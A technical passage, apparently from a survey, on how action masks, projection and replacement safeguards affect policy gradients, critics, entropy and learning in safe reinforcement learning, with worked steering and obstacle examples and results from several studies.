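When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, masking keeps the gradient valid as long as the update uses the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón show this with a policy that gives four actions the same *logit*, the unnormalised number that softmax turns into a probability. Each action then has probability 0.25. If the agent picks the first action and earns a return of 1, the gradient with respect to the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If a mask forbids the third action, the other three have probability 1/3 each, and the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update doesn't change the forbidden action's logit.

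This is a valid policy gradient because the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. In a given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

Programmers can also get this wrong by drawing actions from the masked distribution but computing the gradient from the unmasked one, which Huang and Ontañón tested as a "naive" version. Dropping the normalising constant of a truncated Gaussian is the same mistake. In the example, if all three allowed actions earn a return of 1, there is nothing to learn and the correct gradient averages zero. The naive gradient instead averages 0.08 for each allowed logit and -0.25 for the forbidden one.

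In the strategy game, the naive version made PPO's policy change far more between updates than any other method tested. On the largest map, agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct version. On the smallest map, however, the naive agents earned a reward of about 60 instead of 40, because they learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. Each figure is an average of only four runs.

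### What goes wrong without a mask

Agents without a mask learn much worse, and a valid gradient doesn't explain why. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In the dungeon game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase, so training makes it less probable everywhere else. The network uses the same parameters in all states, so "descend" also becomes less probable on staircases, before the agent has reached one.

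A proven bound applies to policies whose logits are linear in a set of shared features. The changes to the logits in one update add up to zero, as in (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the average logit stays the same. If all $n$ actions start with equal logits, the softmax denominator therefore never falls below its starting value. Once the logit of "descend" on the staircase has fallen by $K$, the probability of "descend" is at most $e^{-K}/n$. Craftax has 43 actions, so a fall of 5.5 reduces the probability from 0.023 to below 0.0001.

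Their measurements are consistent with this. Without a mask, the probability of descending on a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents recovered, but only after much of their training, and the final returns differed much less. With the largest network, masked agents reached 45.6 and unmasked agents 43.9, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agents were slightly ahead.

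Zabounidis and colleagues tested only discrete actions, but a simple calculation suggests that Gaussian policies could have the same problem. Suppose a car needs a steering value above 0.7 only at rare junctions. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the policy samples such values 8% of the time. If training on the motorway shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, the chance drops to roughly one in a trillion. Many PPO implementations use one standard deviation for all states, so it would shrink at the junctions too.

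### Which action to store

A mask can affect more parts of a learning algorithm when the actions are continuous. Experiments have isolated only a few of these effects, so the rest have to be worked out from the algorithm's formulas.

One part is the record of each step. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, which they call learning tuples. All of them contain the state before and after the step, but they differ in the action and the reward:

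| Learning tuple | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | raw action | reward for the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | raw action | the same reward, minus a penalty if the raw action was unsafe |
| Safe action | executed action | reward for the executed action |
| Both | one record of each of the previous two kinds if the raw action was unsafe | as in those two kinds |

The naive tuple, which is unrelated to naive masking, is the right choice for a mask that remaps actions. In the steering example, where the mask multiplies every raw action by 0.4, evaluating the raw Gaussian's score at the executed action can reverse the sign of an update.

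The error doesn't average out either. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the executed actions average 0.08, so the score averages

$$\frac{0.08-0.2}{0.5^2}=-0.48$$

when it should average zero. As with the missing correction for a truncated policy, errors in the critic's predictions can then move the policy's mean even when all actions are equally good. Storing the executed action is consistent only if the algorithm also uses the probability density of executed actions.

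Krasowski and colleagues compared the choices of training tuple for replacement and projection, but not for masking, where they consider only the raw action meaningful. On a simulated 2D quadrotor, averaged over five algorithms with ten runs each, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward for both methods. Storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, and the harm was particularly clear with PPO. They explain that PPO assumes its data come from the current policy, which did not choose the replacement actions. Remapping changes almost every action, so storing the executed action should be at least as harmful there, though this is an inference.

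### Part of the environment or part of the policy

Storing the raw action amounts to treating the mask as part of the environment. If $g_s$ is the mask in state $s$, this combined environment responds to a raw action $a$ as the real system would respond to $g_s(a)$. Standard algorithms can then run unchanged. The agent can still take every action the mask allows, because at least one raw action maps to each.

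This works only if the mask depends only on the state. If the mask stores the side on which the car is passing an obstacle, for example, the state must include that side. A mask can also change during training, for instance when the verification procedure estimates tighter bounds on the wind. A raw action of 1 may have produced a steering value of 0.4 last week and may produce 0.6 today. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse old records, would then learn from raw actions that now correspond to different steering values. Records of executed actions would still be correct because the car has not changed.

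Stolz and colleagues treat their masks as part of the policy for three reasons. First, the policy's actions are easier to interpret, since a list of generator coordinates means little to a human. Second, truncation becomes possible, because it needs the policy's distribution and not just a single action. Third, the gradient can take the mask into account. They acknowledge that the practical benefit of including the mask in the gradient could be minor, and they call for tests on a variety of tasks.

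The 2026 experiments of Stolz and colleagues showed a clear benefit in the case of truncation. There seems to be no such comparison for masks that remap actions, where the formulas predict a smaller difference.

### Two scores for the same executed action

If a remapping mask is one-to-one, the raw action and the executed action have the same score, as the previous sections showed. But some masks map many raw actions to the same executed action, such as a generator mask with more generators than action dimensions, or any mask that first clips the raw action to its range.

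The two scores then differ, but they are closely related. The probability of an executed action $\tilde a$ is the sum of the probabilities of all raw actions that lead to it:

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)=\sum_{a:\,g(a)=\tilde a}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. Differentiating, and using $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, gives

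$$\nabla_\theta\log\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)=\sum_{a:\,g(a)=\tilde a}\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The fractions are the probabilities of the raw actions, given that $\tilde a$ was executed. The score of $\tilde a$ is therefore the average score of the raw actions that could have produced it, weighted by these probabilities.

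In the steering example, 5.5% of raw actions are above 1 when the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The mask clips them to 1, and the car executes 0.4 for all of them. The score with respect to the mean is 3.2 for a raw action of 1 and 5.2 for a raw action of 1.5, although the car does the same thing. The average score of all raw actions above 1 is 4.05, which is also the derivative, with respect to the mean, of the log probability that the raw action is above 1.

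The raw-action and executed-action scores both give an unbiased gradient. The reward depends on the raw action only through the executed one, so all raw actions that map to the same executed action have the same advantage. Replacing their scores with the average therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged and lowers its variance. *Marginal Policy Gradients* extends this result to policies that first make a discrete choice and then pick continuous values for it. For these policies, only the continuous part of the score changes.

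The amount of noise the raw score adds depends on the mask. A generator mask has $P$ generators and $N$ action dimensions. If the policy's latent coordinates are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no clipping occurs, the variances of the score's components add up to $P/\sigma^2$ for the latent action and $N/\sigma^2$ for the executed one. The walking robot has 36 generators and six action dimensions, so its latent score would have six times the variance of its executed score, which could make the gradient much noisier. However, most of this robot's latent actions need clipping, so the formula for the executed score doesn't apply.

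PPO makes a further difference between the two. It compares the probability of each action under the new and the old policy, and when the action was good it stops encouraging an increase beyond a set ratio, often 1.2. For a one-to-one mask, this ratio is the same for raw and executed actions because the Jacobian cancels. For a many-to-one mask, it isn't. Suppose an update raises the steering policy's mean from 0.2 to 0.25:

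| Action | Ratio of new to old probability |
|---|---|
| Raw action 1 | 1.17 |
| Raw action 1.5 | 1.29 |
| Executed action 0.4, from any raw action of 1 or more | 1.22 |

With a limit of 1.2, PPO would keep raising the probability of the first raw action but not the second, although both lead to the same steering. If it used the ratio for the executed action, it would treat them the same. The executed ratio is again an average of raw ratios, but capping an average at 1.2 is not the same as averaging capped ratios. The choice of ratio can therefore change PPO's updates even when they are averaged over many samples, unlike those of the plain policy gradient.

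A generator mask can produce a more extreme case. With the three generators (0.5, 0), (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.5), adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the latent action leaves the agent's actual action unchanged unless the result needs clipping. If an update moves the latent mean in that direction, the raw ratios change and PPO may limit further changes, even though the agent behaves as before. These differences follow from the formulas, but how much they matter in practice is an open question.

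### Entropy before and after the mask

Because SAC rewards randomness, it matters whether the algorithm measures the policy's entropy before or after the mask. For a one-to-one mask with Jacobian $J$, the two are related by

$$\mathcal{H}(\tilde\pi)=\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log|\det J(a)|\big]$$

If a rescaling mask halves the range of each of two actions, the determinant is 1/4 and the entropy drops by $\log 4\approx 1.39$ nats.

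In a single state, the shift doesn't change the rescaling mask's policy gradient, because it doesn't depend on the policy. But SAC's critic adds up the entropy bonuses from all future steps. Measuring entropy after the mask, rather than before it, therefore makes states with a large safe set more valuable and gives the agent a reason to stay where it has room to move.

The effect can be large. On their quadrotor task, Krasowski and colleagues ran SAC with a discount factor of 0.98 and an entropy weight of 0.1. With these settings, a shift of 1.39 nats changes the entropy bonus by 0.14 per step, or by a discounted total of 6.9 for an agent that stays in such states forever. The reward is at most 1 per step, so the highest possible return without the bonus is 50.

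For a rescaling mask, measuring the entropy after rescaling is equivalent to subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the safe set shrinks. This penalty might be useful, since a small safe set often means danger is near, but it might also keep the agent away from a narrow passage that leads to the goal.

The ray mask compresses actions by a factor $k(d)$ that depends on their direction $d$ from the centre of the safe set. The correction to the entropy is $N\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log k(d)]$, which depends on how often the policy chooses each direction. Suppose the steering range is −1 to 1 and the safe interval is −1 to 0.7, with its centre at −0.15. The mask leaves actions to the left of the centre unchanged and multiplies distances to the right by 0.74, whose logarithm is −0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.5, and ignoring clipping, the correction is −0.19 for a policy with mean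 0 and −0.07 for one with mean −0.5. The policy that steers left therefore gets a larger entropy bonus, even though the raw policy is equally random in both cases.

The Jacobian drops out of the score for each action but remains in the entropy's gradient here. It would also affect a PPO agent with an entropy bonus if the bonus were computed from the executed actions.

A mask can also disrupt automatic entropy tuning. Many SAC implementations adjust the weight of the entropy bonus until the policy's entropy reaches a target, by default minus the number of action dimensions, or −2 for two actions. If the mask leaves only a tenth of each range from −1 to 1, the entropy can be at most about −3.2, the value for a uniform distribution over the safe set. An algorithm that measured entropy after the mask could never reach the target in such states. If these states made up most of its training data,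 it would keep raising the weight until the bonus outweighed the task reward. Measuring entropy before the mask avoids this, as does adjusting the target to the size of the safe set.

None of these calculations shows which choice leads to better agents. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) provides indirect evidence from tasks without masks. In a vehicle task and a quadrotor task, the entropy bonus dominated SAC's value estimates and steered the policy towards worse actions. A version of SAC that sometimes leaves the bonus out of policy updates performed better. In another task, with a wall between the agent and its goal, the bonus guided SAC towards the ends of the wall, while PPO stayed stuck in front of it. An entropy shift caused by a mask could plausibly help or hurt in the same ways.

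Stolz and colleagues corrected the log-probability and the entropy together in their experiments on truncated policies, so we can't tell from their results either how much each correction contributed.

### The critic's targets

PPO's critic estimates the return from a state. It learns from the rewards that the agent actually received, so it needs no information about the mask. Off-policy critics estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of an action, and they learn partly from their own predictions. The target for a step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$ is

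$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $a'$ is an action that the agent would take next.

Krasowski and colleagues discuss how a mask affects DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm for finite lists of actions in which the next action $a'$ is the one with the highest estimated value. With a mask, the maximum has to range over the safe actions only. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 5 to keeping the lane, 4 to braking and 9 to a forbidden lane change. The agent has never tried the lane change in such a state, so the 9 is a guess. Including it would make the estimated value of the previous state much too high. Normally, an agent corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting a worse result than estimated. Here the mask prevents the trial, so the error could persist and spread to earlier states.

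TD3 and SAC take $a'$ from the policy instead of searching for a maximum. Two designs are consistent:

- The critic learns the values of raw actions. The mask is part of the environment, and the targets use the policy's raw output.
- The critic learns the values of executed actions. The program then has to apply the next state's mask to $a'$ in the target and the current state's mask to the policy's output in the policy update.

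Mixing raw and executed actions leads to errors. Suppose the best steering value is 0.2, which the mask produces from a raw action of 0.5. A critic trained on executed actions will peak at 0.2. If the policy update passes raw actions to this critic, the policy learns to output a raw action of 0.2, which the mask turns into 0.08.

With the second design, the program must either store the safe set of the next state with each record or recompute it. A box takes only two numbers per action dimension to store, while recomputing the set may mean solving a cone program for every record in every batch. But records stay valid when the mask changes, and the critic can learn that the same steering value has similar effects in similar states, whatever the mask.

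TD3 also adds random noise to $a'$ so that the critic doesn't rely on narrow peaks in its estimates. Krasowski and colleagues set the standard deviation of this noise to 0.12 for the quadrotor. If the safe range extended only 0.1 to either side of the chosen action, noise added after the mask would often produce unsafe actions, whose values the critic hasn't been trained to estimate. Adding the noise before the mask avoids this, but the mask then shrinks the noise along with the action. For example, a mask that scaled actions by 0.4 would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.05.

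SAC's targets also include the entropy bonus. An implementation should compute this bonus at the same point in the targets and the policy update, either before or after the mask. Otherwise, the critic and the policy are trained on slightly different objectives. Stolz and colleagues left SAC's gradient under the ray and generator masks to future work.

### The same output, a different action

Under a remapping mask, the effect of a raw action depends on the safe set. Suppose the best steering value is 0.2 in three situations. The policy network would need a different output in each:

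| Safe steering range | Raw action needed for 0.2 |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | −0.78 |

With the mask, the network's output must be a complicated function of the state to hold the steering constant. If another car appears and the safe range changes abruptly, the output has to jump to keep the steering steady. The network can learn this in principle, because the safe set depends on the state, but it would have to imitate a reachability computation and the solution of an optimisation problem.

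The same property can make learning easier. For the car that approaches a wall, the fastest safe driving always uses the highest acceleration allowed. That limit changes with position and speed, but a policy with a rescaling mask only has to output 1 in every state. Remapping should therefore suit tasks in which the best action keeps the same relative position in the safe set. Truncation leaves safe actions unchanged, so it should suit tasks in which the best action changes little between states. No experiment seems to have tested this prediction.

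One remedy is to give the mask to the policy network as an extra input, which takes little extra computation because the program has already computed the safe set. The input could be the lower and upper limits for a box, or the centre and scales for a zonotope with fixed generator directions. If the mask depends on something outside the state, such as a remembered side, the extra input also makes the environment predictable again.

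Krasowski and colleagues suggest that informing the agent about the reduced action space could speed up learning, but leave the question to future research. *CAMEL* gives the policy network the current action bounds along with the state. But it also turns the mask on and off at random, so the benefit of the extra input alone is unclear.

In a related experiment with discrete actions, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid, as an additional task alongside masked PPO. With their largest network, the return in Craftax rose from 45.6 to 48.8, even though the agents still had the true mask. They write that the benefit holds for all the networks they tested, but their figures are less clear. The return was 38.1 with the additional task and 38.3 without it for a recurrent network, and 28.7 with it and 30.4 without it for a simple feedforward network.

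### Learning without unsafe actions

A masked agent never learns what unsafe actions do. Krasowski and colleagues note that agents without safeguards may therefore sometimes know more about the dynamics. The missing experience is harmless as long as the mask stays the same. But if engineers later improve the verification procedure and the safe steering range grows from ±0.4 to ±0.6, the agent will have no experience of the newly allowed actions. With a rescaling mask, it will also start using them immediately, because a raw action of 1 will now map to 0.6 instead of 0.4.

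Removing the mask altogether has measurable effects, at least for discrete actions. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and then tested them without it, and Zabounidis and colleagues did the same:

| Task | Return with mask | Return after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, 4 by 4 map | 40 | 33.5 |
| Strategy game, 10 by 10 map | 40 | 25.9 |
| Strategy game, 16 by 16 map | 40 | 17.3 |
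| Strategy game, 24 by 24 map | 40 | 17.4 |
| Craftax, largest network | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| MiniHack corridor, largest network | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The agents in the strategy game kept some useful behaviour, although on the largest map, where they took at most 200 actions per game, about 150 of those actions selected a square without a usable unit. The Craftax agents failed completely, possibly because Huang and Ontañón masked only two of the eight parts of each action in the strategy game, so their agents had to learn which values of the other six were valid.

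Agents come to depend on the mask because the masked gradient is zero for a forbidden action's logit. Training never lowers that logit directly, so the network isn't trained to avoid the action. Zabounidis and colleagues found that after masked training, the network's internal features were nearly the same in states where an action was valid and states where it wasn't, with a correlation of at least about 0.8. The additional prediction task reduced the correlation to about 0.4.

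The network's own predictions can then replace the true mask. In Craftax, agents with a predicted mask reached a return of 43.2, about the same as agents trained without any mask. Their predictions were trained with a loss that gives most weight to mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour. A standard loss for rare categories gave a return of only 21.2.

Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, also object that a masked agent still needs its mask after training. They use an external mask for unpredictable events such as machine breakdowns, but try negative gradients to teach the network to follow the fixed rules of the factory scheduling problem and avoid invalid actions by itself.

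The predictions of Zabounidis and colleagues were about 99% accurate, which may be enough for a relevance mask but not for a safety mask.

Removing the mask should do even more damage with continuous actions, because it can change safe actions too. A policy trained with the rescaling mask outputs 0.5 to steer at 0.2. Without the mask, the car steers at 0.5, outside the safe range of ±0.4. Truncation does not change safe actions, but the policy's mean can drift far outside the safe set during training. If the mean has reached 2, an agent without its mask will steer fully to the right.

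## Do projection and replacement disturb learning less?

Projection and replacement change only unsafe actions, so a safe network output produces the same action even when the rest of the safe set changes. For example, if the policy outputs a steering value of 0.2 and 0.2 is safe, the car steers at 0.2. But many unsafe actions lead to the same result, so the agent may get no information about how to get back to the safe set.

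### Where the unsafe actions go

In the steering example, the policy has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, and 46% of the raw actions are unsafe. Each method sends them somewhere else:

| Method | Where the unsafe 46% go | Average executed action | What the method has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 34% to 0.4 and 12% to −0.4 | 0.11 | constraints that an optimiser can search |
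| Backup action of 0 | all to 0 | 0.02 | a test for single actions, and one safe action |
| Random replacement | evenly over the safe range | 0.02 | a test for single actions, and a way to draw safe ones |

The raw policy is 2.1 times as likely to steer near 0.2 as near −0.4, but after random replacement the ratio is only 1.4.

The information a method needs often decides the choice between projection and replacement before anyone considers the effect on learning. Replacement works with a safe set of any shape, and the backup controller can be a by-product of the verification. For example, the algorithm that computed the invariant set for Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor also supplied a controller that keeps the drone inside it. Projection needs a convex safe set to ensure that the closest safe action is always unique, and it has to solve an optimisation problem whenever the raw action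 is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles in projection based on predictive control without losing the safety guarantee.

Some methods in their review are compromises between projection and replacement. One samples several random actions near the unsafe one and executes the closest that passes the safety test, or a backup action if none does. This approximates projection but only requires checking whether individual actions are safe. Another replaces the unsafe action with the one that leads furthest from danger, which its developers argue works better than projection when the model is uncertain.

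Replacement can also give the agent a stronger reason than projection does to avoid unsafe actions. Suppose the best steering value is 0.3 and the reward is minus the squared distance from it. Projection turns a raw action of 0.9 into 0.4, which gives a reward of −0.01. A backup action of 0 gives −0.09, and random replacement gives −0.14 on average. This may be why agents with random replacement triggered the safeguard much less often than agents with projection in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments.

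However, a replacement that depends only on the state replaces all unsafe actions in that state in the same way. If a deterministic policy's action is well outside the safe set, training then provides no information about which direction leads back to the set. Projection preserves some of this information.

### Action aliasing

In the obstacle example, an agent at the origin chooses a move $(x,y)$, and moves with $x\le 0.7$ are safe. Projection turns the raw actions (0.8, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) all into (0.7, 0.5), so the agent ends up in the same place and receives the same reward each time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues) calls this *action aliasing*.

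The same thing happens with any half-plane $n^\top a\le b$, where $n$ has length one and points out of the safe set. The closest safe action to an unsafe action $a$ is

$$\tilde a=a-(n^\top a-b)\,n$$

Moving the raw action further out by $t\,n$ increases the bracket by $t$, so the formula subtracts an extra $t\,n$ and $\tilde a$ stays the same. All raw actions on a line perpendicular to the edge therefore give the same $\tilde a$.

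The effect on learning depends on where the projection sits. If it is part of the environment, the critic learns the values of raw actions. An exact critic gives the same value to every raw action on such a line, so it is flat in the direction $n$. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic learns the values of executed actions, and the program differentiates through the projection. The projection's Jacobian is

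$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}=I-nn^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the numbers are for the obstacle example. The matrix has rank one instead of two, and it removes the part of the gradient that points along $n$.

Suppose the return is highest at (0.3, 0.8) and falls with the squared distance from there. At the executed action (0.7, 0.5), the gradient of the return is (−0.8, 0.6), so the agent should move less to the right and more to the side. But with either design, the exact gradient for the raw action (1, 0.5) is (0, 0.6), so training moves the raw action to (1, 0.8) and stops. The agent executes (0.7, 0.8) and never learns to use the better action inside the safe set, (0.3, 0.8).

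Aliasing is worse at a corner of the safe set. If moves with $y>0.5$ were unsafe too, every raw action with $x>0.7$ and $y>0.5$ would become (0.7, 0.5), and the whole gradient would vanish. When the action is a single number, such as a steering angle, there is no other direction, so the gradient is zero for every raw action beyond the edge. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the *zero-gradient problem* in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*. They compare it to a network that ends in a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the raw actions are likely to be far from the safe set.

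A curved edge also weakens the rest of the gradient. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive the Jacobian for general safe sets:

$$\frac{\partial\tilde a}{\partial a}=T\,(T^\top H\,T)^{-1}\,T^\top$$

The columns of $T$ are the directions along the edge, and $H$ is the identity matrix plus a term for the edge's curvature, which is zero when the edge is flat. For a round safe set of radius $r$ and a raw action at distance $\rho$ from its centre, the formula multiplies the gradient along the edge by $r/\rho$, halving it when the raw action is twice as far from the centre as the edge is.

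Gros and colleagues warn that leaving this matrix out biases the gradient. In the obstacle example, the update would then use (−0.8, 0.6) instead of (0, 0.6). Here the error would help, because it moves the raw action back towards the safe set. If the best action lay beyond the edge, the same error would keep pushing the raw action outward. The executed action would not change in this state, but the network shares its parameters across states, so the drift could change its actions in other states.

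### Why stochastic policies differ from deterministic ones

In principle, both designs can reach the same return. Projection does not change safe actions, so a policy that outputs only safe actions performs equally well under either design. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value functions are the same.

For some algorithms, the designs don't differ. A2C, which has a stochastic policy, calculates the advantage from the rewards it receives and its critic's state values, then multiplies it by the score of the raw action. Neither the executed action nor the Jacobian appears in this calculation, so every update is identical if both designs start with the same parameters and random numbers. The proof doesn't cover PPO, but the argument should also apply if PPO computes its probability ratios from raw actions.

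The raw score is still valid when the projection is part of the policy, even though the executed actions have no ordinary probability density on the edge of the safe set. Gros and colleagues show this by first replacing the projection with a smooth one-to-one approximation, whose Jacobian drops out of the score. They then let the approximation approach the true projection.

When the safe set is an interval, projection is the same as clipping, so the less noisy score from *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* works too. In the steering example, this method gives every raw action above 0.4 the same score, 2.1.

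Reducing the noise does not solve aliasing. If the policy's mean moves to 2, nearly every draw becomes 0.4, and this shared score falls to 0.005 because the raw scores, though still large, nearly cancel when averaged. A stochastic policy learns to return to the safe set only if enough of its draws land inside the set or if the draws reach different points on its edge.

Deterministic algorithms such as TD3 need the slope of a critic that takes the action as an input. If the critics were exact, the two designs would still have the same gradient, by the chain rule, but they differ because the critics are learned. With the projection in the policy, the Jacobian removes the outward direction regardless of how accurate the critic is. With the projection in the environment, the critic is a neural network that only approximates the flat region, so it usually has some slope there. Markgraf and colleagues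 suggest that this imperfection may help the agent, but a slope that results from approximation is not guaranteed to point towards the safe set.

Value-based methods such as Q-learning have another problem if projection is added only after the agent has chosen its best action. The closest safe action need not be the best safe action. Suppose the value of a move is

$$Q=-\big[(x-1)^2+1.6\,(x-1)\,y+y^2\big]$$

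The best action overall is (1, 0), but projection turns it into (0.7, 0), which has a value of −0.09. The best safe action is (0.7, 0.24), with a value of −0.03. Gros and colleagues recommend searching for the highest value among the safe actions instead of projecting.

### Three ways to bring the policy back

The most common remedy when the projection is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

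$$w\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2$$

The penalty is zero for safe actions and grows with the distance to the safe set. For the raw action (1, 0.5), which is 0.3 from the edge of the safe set, the penalty adds a slope of $-0.6w$ in the $x$ direction, so the critic is no longer flat. The critic also adds up future penalties, so the agent learns to avoid states where the safeguard intervenes often.

In theory, the penalty does not lower the best possible return, because a policy can avoid it by choosing the best safe action directly. But random exploration near the edge of the safe set incurs penalties even when the policy's mean action is safe, and a large penalty weight can make the penalty dominate what the critic learns.

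If the projection is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't correct the projection's Jacobian. An alternative is to add a *distance loss*, the squared distance between the raw action and its projection, to the policy's loss function. This moves the raw action straight towards its projection, but the effect weakens as the raw action approaches the edge of the safe set. If each update removes a tenth of the distance, 0.3 becomes 0.27, then about 0.24, and never reaches zero. The distance loss therefore can't move the policy to a better action inside the safe set.

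Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second network that learns the discounted sum of future penalties for each raw action. The policy update follows the task critic's gradient through the projection and also moves the raw action in the direction that reduces the predicted penalties. The penalty gradient doesn't pass through the projection, so the projection's Jacobian can't remove it. An action at the edge of the safe set may lead to more interventions later, so the predicted penalties can still decrease toward the interior. In an illustration with one fixed state and 50 policy updates, the policy moved into the interior with the penalty critic but stayed at the edge with the distance loss.

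### What Markgraf and colleagues measured

They compared the designs on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising the 2D quadrotor, navigating around three obstacles, and running a household's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows the average test returns for TD3, with the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better:

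| Task | Projection in environment | Projection in policy | Environment with penalty | Policy with distance loss | Policy with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the projection in the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, and several training runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction that a defective Jacobian does more harm than a critic that is not perfectly flat.

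Both policy-side remedies, the penalty critic and the distance loss, improved the returns on all four tasks. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and energy management, and the distance loss did better on navigation. In navigation, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is often on the edge of the safe set, and the policy then doesn't need to reach the interior.

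According to the statistical tests, at least one policy-side remedy always performed as well as the penalty in the environment, or better. But this comparison favors the policy side, because its best result is chosen from eight (two remedies with four weights each) and the environment side's from only four. The returns also varied widely. On the quadrotor, the two best versions had standard deviations of 10 to 12, while their averages differed by only 1.5.

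For TD3 on the pendulum, raising the reward penalty's weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the return from −13.2 to −45.5, while the distance loss gave returns of about −8 to −9 at every weight tested.

Aliasing also harmed A2C. On the pendulum, its return was −177 without a remedy, and the safeguard intervened about 170 times per episode. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −25 and nearly eliminated the interventions. A distance loss on the policy's mean raised the return to between −7 and −8 with almost any weight. On navigation, however, A2C did best without any remedy. A penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19 to −50 and increased interventions from 57 to 100 per episode, although it was meant to reduce them.

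For A2C, a reward penalty and a penalty critic should produce identical agents, and the printed results are the same on three tasks. The paper doesn't explain why they differ on energy management, with 7.3 interventions against 0.6 at a weight of 0.5. The paper's column for A2C with the distance loss on this task also repeats the TD3 results exactly, apparently because of a copying error, so it can't be used as evidence.

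Differentiating through the projection takes much longer than leaving it in the environment. TD3 took 3.6 times as long on navigation, 6 times as long on the pendulum and about 12 times as long on the other two tasks. The slowdown was smallest on navigation because its safe action set is available directly, so the optimiser only has to keep a point inside a known set. On the other tasks, it has to keep a reachable set inside an invariant set. Markgraf and colleagues used a general-purpose library and expect newer ones to reduce the slowdown.

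### Training without differentiating the projection

Lin and colleagues avoid the Jacobian by giving the policy network a target action to imitate. They use the Frank–Wolfe method, a technique from 1956 for optimising within a convex set. For each state in a batch, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Project the raw action onto the safe set. In the obstacle example, (1, 0.5) becomes (0.7, 0.5).
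2. Compute the critic's slope at the projected action, which is (−0.8, 0.6).
3. Find the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of this slope. In the safe box $[-1,0.7]\times[-1,1]$, this is (−1, 1).
4. Move a small part of the way there. A step of 10% gives the target (0.53, 0.55).
5. Train the network to bring its output closer to the target, using the squared error.

The network's output now moves left as well as sideways. Even if the critic's slope pointed outwards, the target would be a safe action, so minimising the squared error would still move the raw action back towards the safe set. Without constraints, the algorithm is equivalent to DDPG. Lin and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and a separate action stored for each, the policy never gets worse and converges to a point where no small safe change improves it. The proof assumes exact values and doesn't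 cover neural networks.

They also measured the zero-gradient problem directly, in a task that distributes 150 bikes among five stations. When they differentiated through a projection layer, the gradient was never zero at the layer's output but was close to zero at its input for most of training, so the projection was removing the gradient.

On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on the total power of its joints, their method reached an average return of 6,513. DDPG reached 2,747 with ordinary projection, 3,065 with an added penalty, and 1,399 with a differentiable projection layer. By the end of training, their method's actions before projection had violated the power limit in 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for PPO and SAC.

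Aliasing doesn't explain the whole difference. In the version with ordinary projection, the critic learned from executed actions, but the policy update used the critic's slope at raw actions, where the critic had hardly any data. A consistent implementation would avoid this mismatch, which the previous section describes. Each average also comes from only five training runs.

### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

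Some simulators can calculate how the reward changes with each action by differentiating through the physics. An algorithm can follow this *analytic gradient* instead of estimating the gradient from random actions. Walter and colleagues tested safeguards with one such algorithm, SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic). SHAC differentiates through a limited number of simulated steps and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after that.

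Every gradient passes through the safeguard before reaching the policy, so a zero in the safeguard's Jacobian blocks it. On the pendulum, where the action is one-dimensional, projection blocks the gradient completely whenever the raw action is unsafe. With projection, two of ten runs never learned the task, compared with one without a safeguard and none with the ray mask.

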